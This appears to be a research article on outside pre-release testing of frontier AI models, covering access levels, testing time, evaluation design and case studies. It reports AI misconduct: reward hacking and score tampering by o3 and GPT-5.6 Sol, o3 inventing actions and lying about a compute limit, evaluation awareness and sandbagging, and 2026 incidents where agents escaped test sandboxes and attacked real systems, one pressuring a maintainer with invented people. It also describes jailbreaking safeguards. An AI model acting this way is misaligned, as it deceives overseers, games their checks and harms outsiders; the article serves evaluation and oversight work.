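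| Raw chain of thought | Read the model's working as well as its answer | Scheming, deliberate underperformance and the reasons for a failure | Exposing text that rivals could use to train their own models |
| White-box access | Inspect and alter the model's internal activity, and retrain it | Hidden behaviour that prompts do not bring out | The greatest risk of theft, and the most staff time to prevent it |

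A chain of thought can show that a model worked out the right answer and then chose to give a wrong one. It can also show that the model recognised it was being tested, which may change how it behaves. But a model does not necessarily write down everything that influences its answer, so a chain of thought with no signs of a problem is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels that combine access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

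At Access Level 1, or black-box access, testers can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. They still get much more than ordinary users do, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chains of thought and the ability to switch filters on and off. The company also tells them the model's standing instructions, which dangerous topics its training data included and, in outline, what the company's own tests found. This is enough to detect obvious vulnerabilities, and Charnock and colleagues think it may suit a minor update or a low-risk model.

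At Access Level 2, testers have grey-box access, a limited view of the model's workings. They can fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. They can also see how the safety filters score each message, and they get log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text.

Log-probabilities help testers detect rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the chance of a particular short answer directly. This works less well for a reasoning model, whose answer depends on a long chain of thought that differs between attempts. Testers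 of such a model may still need thousands of queries. OpenAI capped the number of queries for o3, although the caps were higher than those for ordinary customers.

Access Level 3 is white-box access. Testers can read and change the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text) and train it towards goals they define. They also see the company's full test reports and work directly with its filters. With these tools they may find a backdoor, a behaviour that only appears after a particular trigger, without guessing the trigger. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra time or information cannot fully replace this kind of access.

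The risks to the company grow with each level. A rival could use log-probabilities to estimate details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its layers. Data that removes a model's safeguards would be valuable to attackers if it leaked. At the third level, a tester might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Assessors who work for several developers may also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

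Most of the remedies come from industries where outside inspection is already normal. The company can keep the model on its own servers, give testers accounts that expire, log what they do or have them work on site. This takes staff time, often from the people busiest before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms to reduce the work, and judge that Level 2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

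That seems right for an assessor with good security and a long relationship with the developer. The case for Level 3 is less settled. Charnock and colleagues found no example of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model, so most of the evidence for its value comes from open models, whose internals anyone can study. The methods would probably work on closed models too, but nobody outside the companies has shown how much they would add on a frontier model in the few weeks before a launch.

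An invited researcher with an ordinary API account would not even reach Level 1. This hardly matters for some projects, such as a psychologist's study of how a model changes people's opinions, which needs the model that people will use. But an ordinary account would not suit a researcher who wants to estimate the worst a model could do.

### The case for narrow access

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, argues that companies should match the timing and depth of access to the risk, the planned use of the model and the assessor's qualifications. Under this approach, an unknown researcher who applied through an open call would normally start with less access than METR gets. A company cannot check the security of every university laboratory, and the harm from a leaked account for a helpful-only model could far outweigh the benefit of one more study.

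Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened this argument. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits in two outside cyber evaluations that used reduced safeguards. In one, UK AISI had given the models internet access so they could download tools, and a model used real external accounts and services. In the other, the testing firm Irregular had connected its environment to the internet by mistake, and a model broke into a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise. OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access and for reduced safeguards.

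Newcomers can make the same mistakes as experienced testers. But in both incidents the models got out through an internet connection. A company could require testers to close that connection, or to run the test on the company's servers, and still let them switch the safeguards off. The incidents are therefore a better argument for inspecting the test environment than for giving every outsider a model with its safeguards on.

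Access to information can be as contentious as access to the model. In September 2026, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted any information for an independent audit by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. His letter does not establish that OpenAI did so. An outsider who sees only what a company chooses to share may be unable to tell what is missing.

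### How long the testers had

OpenAI announced the programme on 20 December 2024, closed applications on 10 January 2025 and released o3-mini on 31 January, 42 days after the announcement and 21 days after the deadline.

Both figures are upper limits on the time for testing. OpenAI had to read an application before granting access, and it has not published the date when the first participants got the model. Someone who applied on the last day and waited a week for an answer would have had two weeks left. The first 12 days of the programme also ran through Christmas to New Year's Eve, when many universities are closed.

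The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A researcher would have needed access to o3-mini by 3 January, a week before applications closed, to have 20 weekdays with it before its launch, so late applicants could not have had that long. OpenAI broke no rule by giving them less time, because the code came later and concerns a company's formal risk evaluations.

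OpenAI moved faster than it does in its standing *Researcher access program* for academics, which provides credits for models already on the market. That program reviews applications once every three months and takes another four to six weeks to issue the credits, which would have been too slow to give anyone o3-mini before its release.

Contracted assessors and government institutes often get even less time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In late 2026, SecureBio had 15 weekdays between getting GPT-6.2 Astra and finishing its report. Charnock and colleagues believe no frontier company has given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, but that claim seems too broad, since red teamers worked on GPT-4o from March to June 2024.

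### The dispute over shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (reproduced in Goldbach, 2025, *Need Longer AI Testing Time*). Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the reporter, Cristina Criddle, that the tests had become less thorough. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI hoped to release the following week. OpenAI had announced o3 nearly four months earlier, so a long gap between announcement and release does not guarantee a long test.

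OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to o3 was more than two weeks. This is compatible with the newspaper's account, because one group may have had more than two weeks while others had a few days. OpenAI did not choose the survey's next option, more than three weeks, so even the longest period was well short of 20 business days.

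The article also criticised the depth of the testing. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models on specialised data to find out how dangerous they could become, but it had done only limited fine-tuning of this kind, on an older model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the o3-mini safety report included such a result for GPT-4o but for no newer model. An outside tester with grey-box access could have done some of this work, but fine-tuning takes specialised data, money and more than a few days.

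OpenAI replied that it had shortened its evaluations by making them more efficient, partly through automation. It said there was no agreed way to run fine-tuning tests, but that its methods were the best it could manage and that it described them openly in its reports. It also said it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

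Both sides agreed that testing had become shorter but disagreed about whether it had become worse. Automation works well for tests that already exist, because a computer can run a fixed set of questions overnight and an assessor that tested the previous model can reuse most of its software. It helps less with dangers that nobody has written a test for yet. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work. This single anonymous account does not identify the capabilities, but it describes the sort of discovery that a one-week test would miss.

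### When a short window is enough

A long test has drawbacks. The company's staff have to support the testers, a rival may launch first and customers wait longer for a useful product. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the findings no longer apply to the released version. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this last problem, though they favour longer access. They also note that a company with a tight schedule can partly make up for a short test by providing log-probabilities, which give more precise results from fewer samples. Handing over hundreds of pages of documents helps less, because testers with one week have no time to read them.

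A week or two may be enough for an established assessor to repeat its standard tests on a modest update. The researchers OpenAI invited needed longer, because OpenAI wanted them to develop new evaluations. A new evaluation usually fails the first time for some mundane reason, such as a bug in the software around the model or an ambiguous question. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers given one to three weeks usually lack the time to design a method or repeat a failed test.

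Applicants could do some of the work before access began. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 earlier that December, so they could have built and debugged their tests on it while they waited for an answer. They would have needed results from an older model anyway to show that a danger was new. A company could make this easier by admitting researchers a month or two before the new model is ready and giving them credits for the current one.

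Readers of the results also need to know how much time the testers had. In its principles, SecureBio commits to disclosing its access window, the model configurations it received and, if these were insufficient, how that likely affected its judgement. An invited researcher could do the same in a sentence or two. Readers would then be much less likely to mistake a finding of "no problem" after four days with the safeguards on for one after two months with them off.

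## Designing and running the tests

A researcher with a few weeks of access has to turn a general worry into a test they can run many times and whose results others can interpret. Suppose the worry is that a new model will help criminals break into small businesses. The claim that "the model is good at hacking" is too vague to test, because a model may succeed with one set of tools and fail with another.

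### Stating the claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers three types of claim, and this worry could become any of them:

- **Capability:** the model can get through a simulated office network if it has good tools and enough time.
- **Safeguards:** the product that customers use blocks such an attack, even when a skilled person tries to get around its filters.
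- **Comparison:** the new model gets further through the network than the previous one under the same conditions.

A test of a model's capabilities should give the model every reasonable advantage. A test of its safeguards should use the strongest attack a criminal could realistically manage, and a comparison of two models should test both under the same conditions. A single test will rarely do all three well, so it helps to choose which claim to test before writing any code.

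The worry could also be about what the model would do without being asked. An agent told to repair one company's network might attack another company's to finish the job. OpenAI left such propensities out of the playbook because it thinks more research is needed on how the test set-up affects them. The gap is awkward because OpenAI's 2024 invitation asked for research on propensities as well as capabilities.

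### Choosing the tasks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations advises designers to involve people who know the risk firsthand. Someone who investigates break-ins at small firms, for example, could say which weaknesses are common in real offices. The Forum also suggests measuring marginal risk, which here means how much further a criminal would get with the model than with a search engine. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers considerably, so each task needs several versions of the prompt.

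Some tasks turn out to be impossible because a file is missing or the answer key is wrong. A simple precaution is to have a person solve each task in the same environment before the model tries it.

The choice of tasks also limits what the researcher can conclude. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, a score of 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions supports predictions about similar questions from the same set. It is much less clear what the score implies about a different kind of work, such as breaking into an actual network.

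### Harness, budget and elicitation

The harness is the software around the model in a test. It supplies the tools, keeps track of earlier steps and sets the limits. Some harnesses also use compaction, which preserves the information the model still needs as the record of its work grows. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better with compaction than without it on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. A tester whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model.

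OpenAI now asks capability testers to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. This helps small teams, which can start from a working harness and spend their time on the tasks.

When comparing models, consistency matters more than getting the best performance from each one. METR uses the same tasks, scoring method and small set of harnesses for every model in a batch. When it moved to new testing software, it retested models so that a change in the software would not look like a change in the models.

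The budget can affect a model's score as much as the harness does. Developers measure it partly in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When UK AISI raised the token limit on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the higher limit. A score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do, and the report should state the budget.

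A low success rate may still be alarming if attempts are cheap. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $10, a criminal can expect to pay about $500 per success. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost of a success where testers can measure it.

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full capabilities, and it applies to attacks on safeguards too. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and used Codex to build a harness that applied it automatically to all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. A tester typing prompts by hand might have found that the safeguards resisted simple attacks, but would have learned little about whether they could withstand experts. Testers can also put in too much effort, because an attack that takes a national laboratory's resources is poor evidence of what a petty criminal could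 do.

### Checking what the score means

Before trusting a score, the tester has to look for problems that could have distorted it.

| Problem | Effect on the score | How it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: the model gets credit through a shortcut | Too high | The transcript shows the model using a hidden answer file or exploiting the scorer |
| Contamination: the model has seen the tasks or answers, or finds them online | Too high | The model recalls details of a task that the prompt did not give, or does much worse on new tasks of equal difficulty |
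| Refusal: the model declines the task | Too low as a measure of ability | Failures in which the model made no attempt |
| Broken task: the task is unsolvable or the scoring is wrong | Usually too low | Every model fails, or correct work gets no credit |
| Sandbagging: the model deliberately does badly | Too low | The model fails tasks it can solve in other settings, or its chain of thought gives a reason for failing |
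| Evaluation awareness: the model recognises that it is in a test | Uncertain | The chain of thought mentions a test, or behaviour changes when the scenario becomes more realistic |

Reward hacking can greatly change a test result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated in some of its successful runs, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers should expect to find some.

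The remedy is to read the transcripts, which record what the model did at each step. A small team can't read thousands of long transcripts, but it could read every success its conclusion depends on and a random sample of the failures. UK AISI's free tool, Transect, helps testers follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely.

Private tasks are the best protection against contamination. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in external evaluation, argues that current arrangements do too little to protect testers' secrets, including their unpublished test questions. OpenAI's 2024 terms, for example, let its staff review researchers' prompts. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing some of the questions so that experts can judge the test, and keeping the rest hidden. This would at least keep the hidden questions off the public web, where developers collect much of their training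 data.

### When the model knows it is a test

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging in a situation where the model understood that high scores might block its deployment or lead its developer to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of these runs, and none of the control runs, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised its alignment was being tested. It may have been honest, or it may have behaved well because it suspected what Apollo was looking for.

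Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that measured the effect of such suspicions more directly. Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's chain of thought and counted how often the model then took covert actions. At least in these scenarios, o3 behaved better when it thought it was being tested. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning in another comparison lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

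A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview in 6.5% of cases, whereas the model mentioned a test in 0.8%. Apollo concludes that outside testers need white-box access for this work. Apollo tests models for deception and would benefit from such access, but its argument is sound for claims about whether a model would deceive people.

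A researcher with an ordinary account can do less. They can base scenarios on real work and run each in a more realistic and a less realistic version. If the model behaves worse in the more realistic version, the original result was probably too favourable. Removing clues from the environment also helps. UK AISI once put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and took some precautions to hide who was running it, but the agent still identified the institute by name.

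### How many runs are enough

Some of the most worrying behaviours are rare, and a short test can miss them. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a behaviour occurs on average once in 1,000 runs, testers have about a 63% chance of seeing it in 1,000 runs and need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance.

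A test that needs 3,000 runs may not fit into the time available. If each run takes an hour and the company allows ten at once, the runs take twelve and a half days without a break, which is more than half of a three-week access period.

The same formula helps interpret a test with no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, a tester would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs, so a clean result leaves open a rate of up to about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. A rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 failures in a million uses.

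These figures hold only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. A tester who runs three scenarios 100 times each learns a lot about those scenarios but very little about a fourth. For an unfamiliar risk, it is often better to spread the runs over many scenarios first and then repeat the ones with suspicious results. UK AISI has released a tool for the second stage, optstop, which continues testing only where results are not yet precise enough.

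### Repeating the test on the release version

Later training can remove a fault that testers found, or create a new one. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An outside tester with a checkpoint from those three days could have accurately reported behaviour that the released model never learned.

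A tester may approve an early checkpoint that later training makes worse, which is more dangerous than reporting a flaw that later training fixes. The company can also change the filters around the model and the instructions it gives the model. After these changes, findings about what a model knows will probably remain accurate more often than findings about how it behaves.

A researcher who gets both an early checkpoint and the final candidate, as o3's contracted assessors did, can explore freely on the first and repeat a short, fixed set of tests on the second. That set should include the tests that produced the most serious findings and a few that found no problem, because the final candidate may have new faults. A researcher who gets only the early checkpoint can still publish, but should describe the results as findings about that checkpoint.

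### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, several companies and testers discovered that models in cyber evaluations had acted against real systems. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of one of its own test environments, and Anthropic then reviewed its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet from or through an outside tester's environment and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

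Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts to find these cases, but the scan missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

UK AISI noticed its own incident sooner. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. Across ten of these runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

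In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm, though it says some attempts came close to succeeding.

The test design contributed to the agents' misbehavior. Nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

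Some commentators thought evaluators should not be surprised when models told to hack then hack real systems. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), thought it fair to say that the models had exceeded their authorisation. UK AISI had published some of its prompts, so outsiders could check this.

A smaller test could easily have missed the problem. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run out of 35. If its true rate was one run in 35, another 35 independent runs would have had more than a one-in-three chance of producing no such actions. The actual runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts and other material that earlier agents had left online.

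o3 behaved better when it thought it was being tested, but in these incidents the same belief may have made Mythos 5 more willing to attack. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office quotes Anthropic's account of one incident, in which the model recognised that its plan would be a real attack if the environment were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models noticed the test.

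### What the companies changed

On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing. It planned to examine how it identifies risky evaluations and agrees on their scope, and what it expects from testers on isolation, password handling, live monitoring and stopping a test. It also promised clearer procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI does not appear to have published the resulting conditions. In September, it said it wanted assessors to do authorised testing under realistic operating conditions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

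Anthropic published more specific conditions on 31 August. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them:

- Run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox with no connection except to the model, and verify this before every evaluation. Any exception for internet access needs separate discussion with Anthropic.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, offline and under close human supervision.
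- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run, and end the exercise if it goes out of scope.

Anthropic wants testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no internet access. In the July incidents, Claude's prompts stated that it had no internet access when it did. Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real.

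UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs evaluations, and it was resuming most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### The burden on small teams

Outside testers lost time to stricter conditions and to the incidents themselves. Reuters reported that Anthropic stopped external cyber tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks". An outside tester may have only two or three weeks before a launch, so a pause that long could use up the whole period.

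A university team of two could spend longer meeting the new conditions than doing the research. The team would have to build and test a sealed environment, set up a monitor and have somebody available to respond to alerts. Its tests might also be less realistic, because real attackers have internet access. UK AISI is trying to limit this problem with fine-grained network controls, which take expertise to build.

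Even so, the conditions seem justified for agents with reduced safeguards. UK AISI had a security team, but its agents began acting outside their scope on 25 July and the alarm came only on the 28th. A university laboratory might have learned of the problem only when a stranger complained. The risk falls on outsiders who never agreed to take part in an experiment, so a small budget does not justify weaker containment.

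But much safety research does not involve this danger. A psychologist who studies persuasion through written conversations does not need to give the model any tools, and a sealed network would add almost no protection. Anthropic's conditions exempt customers who use models with the normal safeguards. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, developed a matrix that relates types of access to security risks. A company could use a similar matrix to decide which projects need the full set of controls.

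Small teams that do need containment can start from UK AISI's free sandboxing software, but they still have to configure it correctly, and the third-party environments failed because they were misconfigured. It would be better for the company to provide and monitor a sealed environment while the researcher brings the tasks and scoring. The company would also need to keep the researcher's unpublished tasks away from the people who train its models.

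## What outside testers have found before release

A team from Mondragon University and the University of Seville tested o3-mini through OpenAI's early access programme. It only sent the model written prompts and judged the replies, so it did not need a sealed environment. The team sent 10,080 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and confirmed 87 unsafe replies, or about 0.86% (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025, *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*). This rate is hard to interpret because OpenAI's filters stopped almost half of the prompts and an older language model did most of the judging.

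### Ten thousand prompts for o3-mini

The team used ASTRAL, a tool it had built before the programme. ASTRAL uses a language model to write test prompts. Each prompt combines one of 14 subjects, such as animal abuse or terrorism, with one of six writing styles, such as slang or role-play, and one of five kinds of persuasion, such as citing an expert or presenting a false fact. ASTRAL writes the same number of prompts for each of the 420 combinations, so no subject is neglected.

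ASTRAL helps the model that writes the prompts by retrieving examples of unsafe content on the subject, showing it samples of the writing style and searching recent news for material. Newly written prompts go out of date more slowly than a fixed list, and the tested model can't have seen them in training.

The researchers ran two sets of prompts. They had generated the first in November 2024, using three versions of ASTRAL and three prompts per combination, which gave 3,780 prompts. They began the second in January 2025, using only the full version and 15 prompts per combination, which gave 6,300. Testing started on 21 January and ended on 29 January, two days before OpenAI released o3-mini.

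The team used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to label each reply safe, unsafe or unknown, because it had been the most accurate judge in an earlier comparison. It labelled 122 replies unsafe and 29 unknown. The researchers read all 151 and confirmed that 79 of the "unsafe" replies and eight of the "unknown" ones were unsafe, so about a third of GPT-3.5's "unsafe" labels were wrong.

Nobody checked the replies that GPT-3.5 had labelled safe, because there were too many. About 5,440 of these were actual answers from the model. If GPT-3.5 had wrongly passed only 1% of them, another 54 unsafe replies would raise the total from 87 to 141. Reading a random sample of 300 would have taken about twice as long as reading the 151 flagged replies, and would have shown whether GPT-3.5 was missing many unsafe ones.

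OpenAI's API rejected 4,491 prompts, or 45%, as policy violations, apparently before o3-mini received them. The team counted all of these as safe outcomes. That is reasonable for measuring what a customer could get from the product, but it is a poor measure of the model's own safety. Of the 5,589 prompts that got through, about 1.6% produced confirmed unsafe replies, nearly twice the headline figure.

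Arrieta and colleagues report that they could not switch the filter off and did not know whether OpenAI would keep it after the launch. They recommended that OpenAI rerun the blocked prompts if it removed the filter.

The filter also weakens their comparison with older models. On the first set of prompts, ASTRAL had found 215 unsafe replies from GPT-4o and 166 from GPT-4, against 49 from o3-mini before manual checking. But the filter blocked more than half of those prompts for o3-mini, and the older models were tested without it. GPT-3.5 flagged as unsafe 2.8% of o3-mini's replies to the prompts that got through, compared with 5.7% of GPT-4o's replies. That makes o3-mini's rate about half of GPT-4o's, rather than about a quarter. This comparison is still rough, because the filter may have removed the prompts o3-mini was most likely to refuse, or the ones most likely to draw unsafe replies.

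The 87 replies also varied in how clearly they were unsafe. The largest group, 33, concerned politics and other controversial topics. Many of the prompts for these referred to President Trump's pardons, then only days old, of people involved in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Another 14 replies concerned animal abuse, and 13 concerned terrorism and organised crime.

Whether a political argument is unsafe depends partly on the reader. The researchers say a reply defending civilian gun ownership would seem less acceptable in Spain than in some other countries. Three of them discussed the borderline cases until they agreed. They did not grade the replies by severity, so a one-sided political answer counts as much as one that helps a terrorist.

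OpenAI already had evidence, apart from ASTRAL's results, that o3-mini sometimes gave harmful answers. OpenAI reported in the o3-mini system card that the model avoided unsafe output 90% of the time on the company's harder set of refusal tests. Gray Swan, a security startup, had let users of its online arena attack a near-final version from 4 January. On average, 3.6% of their attacks succeeded, compared with 1.9% for o1. OpenAI's prompts, Gray Swan's attacks and ASTRAL's prompts differ too much to rank the three rates.

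ASTRAL's most likely contribution was the recent political material, since a fixed test written in 2024 could not include the January pardons. OpenAI could have used the 29 failures from the second set to look for a wider weakness on breaking news, but it has not published any response to them.

### The laptop that o3 did not have

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, tested an early version of o3 by talking to it and following up on odd answers. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), it reported that o3 often claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken, such as running code to get an answer when it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned such a claim, o3 often defended it with more invented details.

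Human testers found the behaviour first. Transluce then used automated investigators, which are AI agents that talk to another model and steer the conversation towards a particular behaviour. These let it try many more questions and follow-ups than its staff could have typed. The human and automated testers produced more than 1,000 conversations, and Transluce found 71 transcripts in which o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop.

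The investigators asked questions likely to produce false claims of this kind, so these figures do not imply that o3 would invent a laptop in about 7% of ordinary conversations. The 71 transcripts are good evidence that the behaviour was not a one-off, but measuring how often users would encounter it requires a sample of ordinary requests.

The released product also differed from Transluce's set-up in that OpenAI launched o3 with a tool for running Python code, so a claim to have calculated something could be true. That might have made false claims rarer, but it would also have made them harder to notice, because users can't tell whether the model used its code tool for a particular sum as easily as they can tell that it has no laptop.

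It is unclear how Transluce got access to o3. OpenAI had offered the model in its open call, but Transluce could also have received it through a private arrangement, so its result cannot be credited to the early access programme. The work is still close to what OpenAI had asked for, because a small outside team noticed something strange, worked out a way to study it at scale and published examples.

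### Reward hacking in o3

While testing how well o3 could do long software and AI research tasks, METR found that the model sometimes cheated. OpenAI (2025) says in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that this work lasted 15 days, while The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reports three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days.

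METR received early checkpoints, some of OpenAI's internal results and help interpreting them. It used two collections of tasks: HCAST, which covers a wide range of autonomous software work, and RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering. In one RE-Bench task, o3 had to make a calculation on a graphics chip run faster. In five out of 24 attempts, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded almost no time.

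Published estimates of how often o3 cheated differ slightly. OpenAI puts the rate at roughly 1% of all attempts, and The Decoder at 1–2%. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives 0.7% for HCAST and says that cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30% there. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. An average across all tasks therefore poorly predicts the rate on any one task.

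METR suggests several reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench, the model could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to exploit and may have led the model to consider exploiting it. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used a different harness for them.

To find the cheating, METR had to examine the runs as well as their scores. On RE-Bench, its staff looked at runs with suspiciously high scores. Where they found cheating, they read every run of that type of task and discovered many attempts to cheat that had not raised the score. HCAST scores cannot go above 1, so an honest success and a dishonest one look the same from the score. For those tasks, METR had another model search the transcripts for suspicious behaviour, and people checked what it flagged.

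METR warned that its count might be much too low. It had spent little time improving the model that searched the transcripts, and its reviewers sometimes had to know a task well to tell a clever shortcut from a forbidden one. Some cases were also hard to classify. On one task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because the model may have learned the habit by cheating in training, but one could reasonably call them mistakes.

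Follow-up tests made it less plausible that o3 had misunderstood its instructions. After o3 planned one of these cheats, METR asked whether the plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. But on other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. When told that its work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR thought the model could probably tell that the scenario was artificial.

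METR could not freely read o3's chain of thought. In a later pilot, it wrote instructions for a classifier to look for signs of reward hacking, and OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI then sent METR the 15 most suspicious cases and ten others chosen at random. METR's staff confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about cheating. This let METR check some of the hidden text while most of it stayed inside OpenAI, but METR had to rely on OpenAI to run the classifier and return the right cases.

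The o3 system card includes METR's finding and reports on tests by two other assessors. Apollo Research gave o3 a limit of 100 computing credits for an urgent job and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. Pattern Labs found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy cyber challenges, seven of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones, and concluded that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help.

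Apollo and Pattern Labs found roughly the kinds of things their tests were designed to find. METR's tasks were designed to measure ability, and METR learned about the cheating only because its staff read the records of the runs.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and a measurement that failed

Fourteen months later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested on the same harness. Cheating was so common that METR's main measurement was unreliable.

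METR had much better access this time. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one with safeguards removed), and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its Codex harness and answered a questionnaire about the risks of its internal models.

On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the secret tests used to score its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

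METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6's time horizon at 50% reliability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test suite has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR got three very different answers, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
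|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the suite can measure reliably |

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which may be wrong, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating runs meant losing results from several of the long tasks that provide the most information about an able model. METR then had too little data at the top of the range, so its upper limit rose to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

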